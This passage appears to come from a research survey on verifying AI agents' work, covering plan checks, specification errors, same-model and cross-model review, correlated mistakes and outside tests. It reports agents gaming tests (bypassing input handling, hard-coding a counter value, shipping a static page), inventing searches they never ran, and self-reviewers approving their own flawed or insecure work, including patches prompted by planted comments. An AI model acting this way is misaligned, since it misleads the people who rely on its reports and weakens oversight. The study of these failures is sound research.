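Agents did better with one extra paragraph of instructions, which told them to set up their tests with the project's own files and tools. On 231 requirements that the researchers had not used to write the paragraph, the share of tests that caught every fault rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

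Clearer requirements also helped. In one project, a requirement named a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compared the whole response. When a researcher rewrote 17 requirements to include this sort of detail, the number of fully effective tests rose from 2 to 14. But the researcher knew what the developers' tests checked, so the result doesn't show how easily an agent could get such detail.

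Even clear requirements don't guarantee thorough tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed specifications for 165 applications and revised them repeatedly to remove ambiguities and contradictions. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the deliberately introduced faults. It seems to have understood the specifications well, since 96.1% of its tests accepted the correct program and the programs it wrote passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

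Some of the tests were too narrow. One specification required a command to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus used two and caught it. An agent can resolve every ambiguity in a request and still accept faulty work if it tests too few cases.

### Building a measurement error into the product

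Sometimes an agent receives a clear requirement that nobody wanted. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that helps agents rebuild existing web applications. The tool records the original application's behaviour as a set of tests, and a separate agent writes a new version that passes them.

In one application, a test typed into a page before the page was ready, so the text disappeared. This happened because the test acted faster than ordinary users did, but the agent treated supporting that speed as a requirement and bypassed the page's normal input handling to make the test pass.

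Another application had an animated counter. The tool recorded its text as "0", while a screenshot from the same run showed "104+", partway through the animation. The agent then built a page with a fixed "104+" instead of a counter. If the agent had planned to display "104+", the page would have passed a check against the plan.

The second case did leave evidence, because the text and the screenshot disagreed. An agent that compared them could have asked which was right or looked for a moving counter. If the tool had recorded only the screenshot, the agent would have had no contradiction to notice.

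A test can also require too little. For a third application, one test checked only that three pieces of text appeared on a page. The agent produced a static page with that text and none of the original's working features.

Fawcett presents the first two cases as examples, not as evidence of how often this happens. They may share a cause, since both involve capturing a page at the wrong moment. Fawcett has since replaced the report and corrected several of its claims, but the listed corrections don't concern these cases.

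### Proofs against the wrong specification

A mathematical proof can be much stronger than a test because it can cover every possible input. But as Howden pointed out about proofs, a program can meet its specification exactly and still not be what the person wants.

Someone might want a program that sorts a list of names but specify only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no names out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be correct, but the program would be useless. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

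Proofs also depend on assumptions about the software around the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

Only some of the 16 bugs were in the specifications. The others were in the code that connected the proven parts to other software and in supporting tools. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proven protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work, and found none, so the proofs did protect the parts they covered.

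MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification may promise too little or too much. If a payment system's specification omitted the guarantee that the system carries out each request at most once, a program could meet the specification and still pay someone twice when a request was repeated.

A specification can also be sound but cover only part of what the user needs. Suppose a proof shows that a program can never crash with a memory error. That guarantee would be valuable, and testing could rarely provide it, but the program could still calculate the wrong answer. A user who needs correct calculations would need a different proof.

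As AI models write more code than people can review, proofs could take over some of the checking, but people would still have to decide what to prove. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, people define a specification generator once for a whole class of tasks, such as translation, so the amount of human oversight stays the same as the number of verified tasks grows. But a mistake in the generator could affect every task that uses it, and all the proofs would still pass.

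## How many failures begin before execution

How much a plan-consistency check can catch depends on how often agents fail by departing from their plans. The most detailed estimate comes from a software development study, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had agents build 50 Python projects from written requirements, then traced 1,000 unmet requirements to their causes. A model drafted the cause labels and people corrected them. All 1,000 failures came from runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

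| Stage | Cause | Share of unmet requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requirement overlooked | 27.9 |
| Planning | Requirement misunderstood or oversimplified | 22.2 |
| Planning | Bad early design decision | 5.6 |
| Execution | Feature depended on another that failed | 21.0 |
| Execution | Only the simplest case handled | 12.5 |
| Execution | Task too hard technically | 3.2 |
| Execution | Information or planned work forgotten | 1.9 |
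| Verification | Agent's own tests too weak | 5.7 |

Planning accounts for 55.8% of the failures (the rows add up to slightly less because of rounding). Let p be the share of failures that begin in planning, and d the share of the others that a plan-consistency check detects. If the check can't see planning errors at all, the share of failures it catches is:

(1 − p) × d

If 55.8% of failures begin before execution (p = 0.558), a check that detects every later error (d = 1) catches only 44.2% of all failures. A check that detects 80% of later errors catches about 35% of all failures.

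The real limit is probably lower, because nearly half of the 44.2% are features that failed only because another feature had failed first. That earlier failure may have begun with a misunderstood requirement. Without these knock-on failures, planning accounts for 71% of the rest and the limit falls to 29%. Some of the other execution errors would also pass a check against the plan. For example, code that handles only the simplest case still matches a plan that never mentioned unusual inputs.

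But comparing the plan with the requirements line by line could catch many of the planning errors without any new information, because it would show which requirements are missing. If this second check caught every overlooked requirement, the two checks together could reach 72.1%. Misunderstood requirements are harder to catch because the reviewer has to read them differently from the agent. Some bad design decisions might become apparent during later work, since Zeng and colleagues define them as decisions that make that work impossible to do correctly.

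These limits are calculated from where errors arise, not measured by running a check. Only one of the study's three set-ups produced a written design. In the other two, "planning" means the stage before coding, so there may have been no written plan to check against.

The set-up with a written design did worst. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it met 32.8% of the requirements, compared with 43.0% for a single agent and 53.5% for a developer followed by a tester. Although the developer could also see the original requirements, Zeng and colleagues suggest that it trusted the design more and so copied the design's mistakes. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, checking the code against the design would have missed those mistakes.

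### Counting departures from the plan

Two other studies counted failures to follow a plan more directly, and both found that they made up about a quarter of the total. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people read 170 failed runs and find the first error in each from which the agent never recovered. The published percentages imply that 41 of these errors (24%) were failures to follow a plan or instruction, with shares ranging from 18% to 33% across the four groups of runs.

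This category is broader than execution slips because it includes breaking a company policy or ignoring a coordinating agent. The largest category was misinterpreting a tool's output, with 52 runs (31%). A plan-consistency check could easily pass these runs, since the agent may have taken the planned step and then misread the result.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 281 errors that people had marked in the work of research agents. Of these, 65 (23%) involved departing from the plan and only 14 (5%) involved a poor plan, though an error could fall into more than one category. The figure for poor plans is far lower than in the software study, possibly because a research question has fewer requirements to overlook than a whole software project.

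Departures from the plan were often serious, making up 52 of the 129 high-impact errors (40%), so a plan-consistency check may be more valuable than their share of all errors suggests. When Jia and colleagues had a separate model judge whether the agents followed their plans, it caught 58 of the 65 departures, which is 21% of all the errors. Only about half of its warnings matched a departure that human annotators had marked, but some of the others pointed to real errors the annotators had missed.

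### Deciding where a failure began

The share of failures that begin before execution also depends on what researchers count as the beginning of a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Claude traced each of 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents, to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 13 runs, the error arose as the team received its task, and in another 24 it arose while an agent was deciding what to do. Together these are 39% of the failed runs, although some of the decisions came partway through the work.

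In 56 of the same study's 95 runs (59%), the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so returning the agent to an earlier point would only have repeated the fault. The study's 39% figure comes from the same runs but is for a slightly different question.

People had already labelled 88 of these runs by marking the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In most of those 37 runs, it chose the earlier step because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, so their reliability is uncertain.

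In 10 of the 13 runs that went wrong at the start, the agents passed on the task incorrectly. Typically, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different question, so the team could have followed its plan perfectly and still answered the wrong question. In another 25 runs, an agent made something up, such as a search it had never done. A check that relied on the agent's own report would not catch the invented search.

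In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. A reviewer who read the whole record might therefore catch many errors that a comparison with the plan would miss.

### Fitting the studies to the four kinds

Other studies sort failures in ways that only partly match the four kinds. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 tasks to three agent frameworks, each with two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), and 104 of the 204 runs failed. They identified 19 causes and grouped them into planning, execution and the final response. Their discussion gives examples from each phase but not each phase's share of the failures, so it can't provide a second estimate of the limit.

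The examples show that an error's phase doesn't determine whether a plan-consistency check would find it. In one task, an agent had to count the functions described on a website. Its code counted every HTML list of a certain type, although websites also use those lists for other things. Lu and colleagues class this as an execution error, but the check could pass because the agent did carry out a step called "count the functions". In another task, the planner stopped to ask permission to use a method the user had already specified. This is a planning error, but it was obvious because the work stopped.

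MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, so categories such as ignoring another agent's input fit poorly. Repeating a step was the most common failure, but with Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in more than half of both successful and failed runs. Wrongly approving a result was a better sign that a run had failed, appearing in 66% of that model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

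Jha and colleagues also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated plan more than half the time. Some agents stopped early because they wrongly thought they had found the cause, while others dropped steps that new evidence had made pointless.

The table matches the main categories in these studies to the four kinds. It also includes the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests plans without carrying them out.

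| Source | Execution slip | Flawed plan | Misread goal | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Planned work forgotten | Requirement overlooked; bad design | Requirement misunderstood | No category |
| Lu and colleagues | Faulty code | Illogical or unrealistic steps | No clear category | No category |
| Sun and colleagues | Not tested | Incomplete or illogical plan | Goal misunderstood | Missing or contradictory information |
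| MAST | Actions contradict reasoning | No clear category | Agent strays from the task | Agent fails to ask for clarification |
| Barke and colleagues | Plan or instructions not followed | Plan doesn't match intent | Plan doesn't match intent | Request lacks information |

Several of these matches are inexact. An agent that overlooks a requirement may have understood it but left it out of the plan, or may never have taken it in, which is closer to misreading the goal. Barke and colleagues define a mismatch between plan and intent once as misinterpreting the user's goal and once as making the wrong plan from a correct understanding. Similarly, one of FEATUREARC's labels covers both wrong logic and misread specifications.

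MAST is the hardest to match because it mostly describes what went wrong, not where the error began. When Wang and colleagues applied its labels to their 95 runs, each common label covered four to 11 combinations of stage and type of information affected. In 44 runs, for example, a check approved a wrong result. The original error was a bad decision in 16 of these runs and invented information in another 16. The rest began with garbled handovers, misread observations or faulty task descriptions.

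### Newer models and clearer requests

The software study's 55.8% may be out of date, because newer models write much better plans. Sun and colleagues asked 12 models for complete plans for 1,109 tasks and had another model judge them. The table shows four of the 12 models. A plan could have several faults.

| Model | Correct plans (%) | Broke a constraint (%) | Illogical steps (%) | Incomplete (%) | Goal misunderstood (%) |
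|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

Better planning doesn't necessarily reduce the share of failures that begin in planning. If a model halves both its planning errors and its execution errors, the share stays the same. The figures for misunderstood goals can't be compared directly with Zeng and colleagues' 22.2%, because they are shares of all plans and count only basic misunderstandings of the task. The 22.2% is a share of unmet requirements and includes misunderstood details.

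Correcting a plan doesn't always make the task succeed either. On 200 tasks from a benchmark for conversational agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its plans after criticism from another model. The share of plans judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Many of the faults in the original plans may have been harmless, or the agent may have failed for other reasons.

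Specification errors are probably more common in ordinary use than these studies suggest, because benchmark designers try to write clear requests. In the software study, people reviewed and corrected the requirements before the agents saw them. In Barke and colleagues' runs, missing information caused 13 of the 39 failures in customer service for a shop, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 8 of the 42 in repairing cloud services. It caused none of the 89 failures in the other two groups.

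Automatic labelling may also hide these errors. Barke and colleagues tested a model that diagnoses failed runs, and in three attempts it labelled none of the 13 customer-service cases correctly. Planning models have a similar weakness with missing information. Sun and colleagues gave impossible tasks to 12 models, and all 12 refused contradictory requests more often than incomplete ones. GPT-5 refused 80% of the contradictory requests and 40% of the incomplete ones.

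### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the errors themselves. In tests of a refund agent, they could plant the wrong meaning of "late" in one run, an incomplete list in another and a skipped payment in a third, then measure how often a check found each error. A brief search found no experiment that planted errors separately in the goal, the plan and the execution. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues altered coding agents' plans, but measured compliance and success, not whether the agents noticed the faults.

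In the closest experiment, reported in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) made agents drift from their goals, repeat themselves, hit a series of tool errors or receive corrupted information. A model acting as judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information. Goal drift is easier to catch than a misread goal because the agent starts with the right goal and the judge can detect the change.

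Two other studies planted faults only in the tools that agents use. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), three kinds of fault produced an error message, and agents noticed all three at almost the same rate. A fourth kind produced no error message, and agents noticed it 32 percentage points less often, missing it in 41% of trials. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents across five set-ups passed an average of 9.2 out of ten runs when a tool failed, but only about 4.8 when it returned bad data. The data source that leaves out 12 late orders also returns bad data without an error message.

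## Review by the same model, a fresh context or a different model

Another look by a model might catch an error the agent missed, but what it can catch depends first on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer that sees only the refund agent's list and payments repeats the plan-consistency check. One that also sees the manager's message and the promised dates can catch the misreading of "late", but it needs other information to find the missing split orders or learn which delays the manager meant.

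Even with the right information, a reviewer may let an error through because it favours its own work or because it makes the same mistake that produced the error. Hiding who did the work could help with the first problem but not the second. A reviewer that misreads "late" in the same way will approve the refunds even if it doesn't know who issued them.

Suppose two reviews each catch 60% of wrong results, and a result passes only if both reviews accept it. Each review misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 16% of wrong results escape both (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same cases, 40% escape and the second review adds nothing. In general, if each review misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r:

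share that escapes = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, 28% of errors go undetected. Adding reviews also increases false alarms. If each review rejects 10% of correct results, two independent reviews reject 19%.

### Reviewing work in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models go easy on their own work. They compared ratings of the same work when it appeared in different places in a conversation. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct the patches were. There were three formats:

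- same turn: the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same response
- previous turn: the patch appeared as the model's earlier response, and the user then asked for a rating
- fresh context: the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, so the model did not see it as its own earlier turn

The researchers used the projects' tests to determine which patches were correct, then calculated a discrimination score, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. When a model rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in a previous turn, and 0.89 when it had written the patch in the same turn. The model ordered a pair wrongly about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn.

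Most of the drop came from higher ratings for incorrect patches, which makes false passes more likely. When a model rated another model's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared as its own earlier response. Developers who test a reviewer only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. In a fresh context, the researchers showed models an insecure patch and either said the model had written it, said another model had written it, or didn't mention an author. A model's average ratings in these three cases usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Removing "you wrote this" from a prompt would therefore do little to reduce the bias, while moving the work to a new conversation reduces it a lot. Giving a model more room to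 reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias can also affect decisions. In another experiment, the researchers hid comments in the code to encourage insecure changes, then kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

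These were short tasks, and the bias may differ in long runs. The reviewers also saw the description of the software problem, so the results don't show how well a reviewer would do who saw only the agent's plan. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own answers in a separate prompt and found that a fresh context doesn't make a poor judge into a good one.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

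Some agent frameworks give the review to a separate agent. In March 2026, Anthropic described a three-agent framework for building applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a detailed product specification, a generator writes the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests the result.

The generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what a feature must do before the generator starts it. The evaluator then operates the running application through a browser, as a user would, and also tests the server and database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is too low, the work fails and the generator gets a detailed explanation.

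An Anthropic engineer used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with three agents, including a planner and an evaluator. In the single agent's version, game characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the planner had also made the project much more ambitious, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

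A later run, which used Opus 4.6 to build a music production program, shows more clearly what the evaluator caught. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Across the project, it missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in parts of the applications that it had not explored thoroughly.

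Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator criticise its own work, but separation alone did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable, so the evaluator's standards came partly from a person.

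Anthropic doesn't describe any agent that checks the planner's specification against the user's request. It told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions because mistakes there could spread through the later work. For the game maker, the planner expanded one sentence into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI level designer, which the request had not mentioned. These additions were welcome because the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious and add AI features. But if a planner added something the user didn't want, the evaluator would probably treat it as a requirement and fail work that left it out. The evaluator tests the finished application thoroughly, but if it uses the specification as its standard, it is still only checking that the application matches the plan.

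### Programs written separately that fail together

Research on shared mistakes began with human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the majority answer becomes the output. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

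Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs, a figure calculated here from the published test statistic. Eight programs failed on the same two inputs.

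About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

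Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent frameworks and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Over a million random inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

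The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' models. Two other conditions in the specification were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, so unclear wording may also have caused some of the shared failures.

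Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. But one very faulty program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would be about 173.

When three programs vote, two can outvote one bad program, but voting does worse when two share a mistake. Eighteen of the programs each failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, and 5,452 failed at least once. These counts are so close that shared mistakes probably explain nearly all the failed votes.

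### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models can reduce this problem without removing it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. They compared the benefit of majority voting with what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

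Groups of three programs achieved 44% of the possible benefit when the programs came from at least two models, but only 27% when they came from one. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be especially useful.

These percentages may not apply to review, which is a different task from writing a program and voting. But they can give a rough idea of how shared mistakes might change the earlier example, in which a second independent review cuts the share of escaped errors from 40% to 16%.

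| Second review | Share of the possible benefit | Wrong results that escape both reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 100% | 16% |
| Overlap like that between different models' programs | 44% | 29% |
| Overlap like that between one model's programs | 27% | 34% |
| Identical misses | 0% | 40% |

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

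In one test where a model's answers served as the marking key for another model, the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

More recent results from other subjects are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

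In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Stronger models and better-trained reviewers

The evidence is mixed on whether better models share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In Nogueira and colleagues' study of model-written programs, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. One possible reason for the difference is that the questions strong models still get wrong tend to have a single tempting wrong option, whereas a program can fail in many ways.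 But programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, even for the stronger models.

There is better evidence that stronger models need less help. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's evaluator found significant problems throughout a build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably on its own, so the evaluator became unnecessary for those tasks. It still helped with parts of the build at the limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic also says Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing code and catching its own mistakes, but the article gives no measurements.

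A strong model can review a weaker one's work, unless the agent already uses the best model. Better instructions can help in that case, as they did when Gemini reviewed its own plans.

Training a model to review might improve its reviews further, since the model could practise on errors it tends to accept. This training needs a reliable source of correct verdicts. If a similar model supplied them, the reviewer could learn to accept the mistakes the two models share, as Kim and colleagues' judges did. Test results or human corrections would be safer, though they would also miss some errors. Anthropic's evaluator improved through new instructions, so its progress is weak evidence of what training could achieve.

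### Who notices a wrong diagnosis

People also find some of their own errors more easily than others. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes. A slip is an intended action carried out wrongly, a lapse is a forgotten action, and a mistake is a wrong intention or method. Slips and lapses correspond to an agent's execution slips, while mistakes include flawed plans and misread goals.

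In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) studied reports of aviation incidents. Most of the errors were lapses or mistakes, and relatively few were slips. Alexander suggests that pilots usually notice and correct slips before they become serious enough to report. Lapses and mistakes were harder for pilots to notice, and in most cases an air traffic controller had to intervene.

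Many of the mistakes came from misunderstandings between pilots and controllers about what the pilot was allowed to do. These are close to misread goals, and a controller is well placed to notice them because the controller gave the instruction. The refund agent's manager is in a similar position. But incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting, so they can't show how often people catch each kind.

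An agent with a written plan should find lapses easier to catch than a pilot does, because a forgotten step remains on the list.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 review by David Woods and colleagues, describes how people can hold on to a wrong diagnosis as evidence against it builds up. The diagnosis often made sense when they had less information. They may overlook the new evidence or explain it away. The review cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as cases where teams seem to have done this.

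Correcting the diagnosis usually takes someone with a fresh point of view, according to 1987 research cited in the review. The ways it mentions to provide one include adding a person with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, and asking someone to criticise the team's conclusions.

When the same model reviews work in a fresh context, it has no earlier judgement to defend, but it has the same training as the agent that did the work. A person new to a control room has no earlier judgement to defend either, and also brings different knowledge and experience. A different model comes closer to that, though studies of shared mistakes suggest that models often differ less than they appear to.

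### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding agents can also lead each one to check less. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the available data, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

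Teams gave less priority to catching sepsis than single agents did, and a stronger model did not reliably make a team safer. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

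The researchers added reviewers who had to approve each coder's work. Depending on the team, the reviewers were extra agents, the other coders or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the records of each run. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less in the news task, where Opus 4.7 was the only model for which they consistently explained any of the gap.

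Each coder could complete its assigned part, and a reviewer could approve it, without anyone checking what the parts did together. The work could pass a comparison with the manager's plan for the same reason. The study is indirect evidence about such checks, because it measured how agents balanced two goals, not how many errors their reviewers caught.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, it brought them within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. The coder in charge of safety used the same model as the rest of the team, so the improvement came from its responsibilities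 and the written requirements rather than from a different model.

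## Outside checks and the failures each one covers

A reviewing model often shares the mistakes of the agent it reviews. An outside check avoids this by drawing on something other than the agent's plan and its reading of the goal, such as a test that someone else wrote. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* provides the largest measurement of how much such a check helps. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of 140 Python projects.

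Ten agents worked through the chains. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent had to build on the code it had written for earlier requests. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, and the agent never learned the result. On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with code that passed every hidden test. The lowest rate was 39%, for Claude Opus 4.8, and the highest was 67%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

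When the same agents started from the developers' own correct code, they completed about 95% of requests. Much of the drop from 95% to 51% would happen even if no mistake affected later work, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of requests gets through 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents came close to that figure, with no failure at any point in 39% of chains. In nearly all the other completed chains, later work repaired an earlier failure. The evidence that mistakes spread therefore comes from the study's controls rather than from the drop itself.

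As a control, the researchers tested whether agents write code that is hard to build on. They gave each agent the same request twice, once starting from its own earlier code, which had passed the hidden tests, and once starting from the developers' code. Success rates differed by less than four points for each of the 11 models compared, and by one point on average.

Next requests failed much more often when they built on code with an undetected mistake. The table gives the share of next requests that failed their own tests, so it leaves out failures carried over from the earlier code.

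| Model | On the developers' code (%) | After an undetected mistake (%) | After a mistake the agent had repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5 | 28.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 | 25.0 | 3.4 |

The comparison between the developers' code and undetected mistakes uses the same requests, so harder requests can't explain the gap, though the gap for Fable 5 could be due to chance. The figures for repaired mistakes are less reliable. Agents did better after a repair than on the developers' code, probably because the mistakes they could repair came before easier requests.

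### Telling the agent that something is wrong

In another experiment, the agent received a message whenever hidden tests failed after a request. The message said only that outside verification had failed and that the agent should fix its work. The agent could then try once to repair it, in a new conversation, before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points across models. In a separate test with three models, a new conversation without the message did not help, so the gain probably came from the message.

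The repairs also did some damage. The share of chains in which a working test broke rose by three to nine points, although for six of the ten models the rise could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the damage to the new conversation, in which the agent had to relearn how its own code worked before repairing it.

The agents repaired a much larger share of mistakes when the message named the failing tests. This table gives the percentage repaired. The researchers tested two models in the conversation where the mistake happened and two in a new conversation.

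| Model | Conversation | One bare message | One message naming the tests | Repeated bare messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 30.0 | 46.4 | 53.9 after eight |
| Kimi K3 | Same | 29.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 after eight |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8 | 44.5 | 28.8 after four |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6 | 37.1 | 14.4 after four |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending a bare rejection three times. For the other two models, even four bare rejections did not work as well as naming the tests once. An agent that gets only a bare rejection has to search for the fault using the same beliefs that led to it, whereas the name of a failing test gives it somewhere to look. More specific messages also led to more damage, because the agents changed more code. Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of its repair attempts when it knew which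 tests had failed, and in 7.2% when it did not.

An outside check can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. When the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by no more than two points for either of the two models they tested. When they rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the gain disappeared, though both models still did slightly better than with no messages.

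### Asking a model for the same signal

Most people who use an agent have no hidden tests, so the researchers also tested whether a model could detect faulty code. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. These were hard cases, since the agent that wrote the faulty code had already submitted it as finished.

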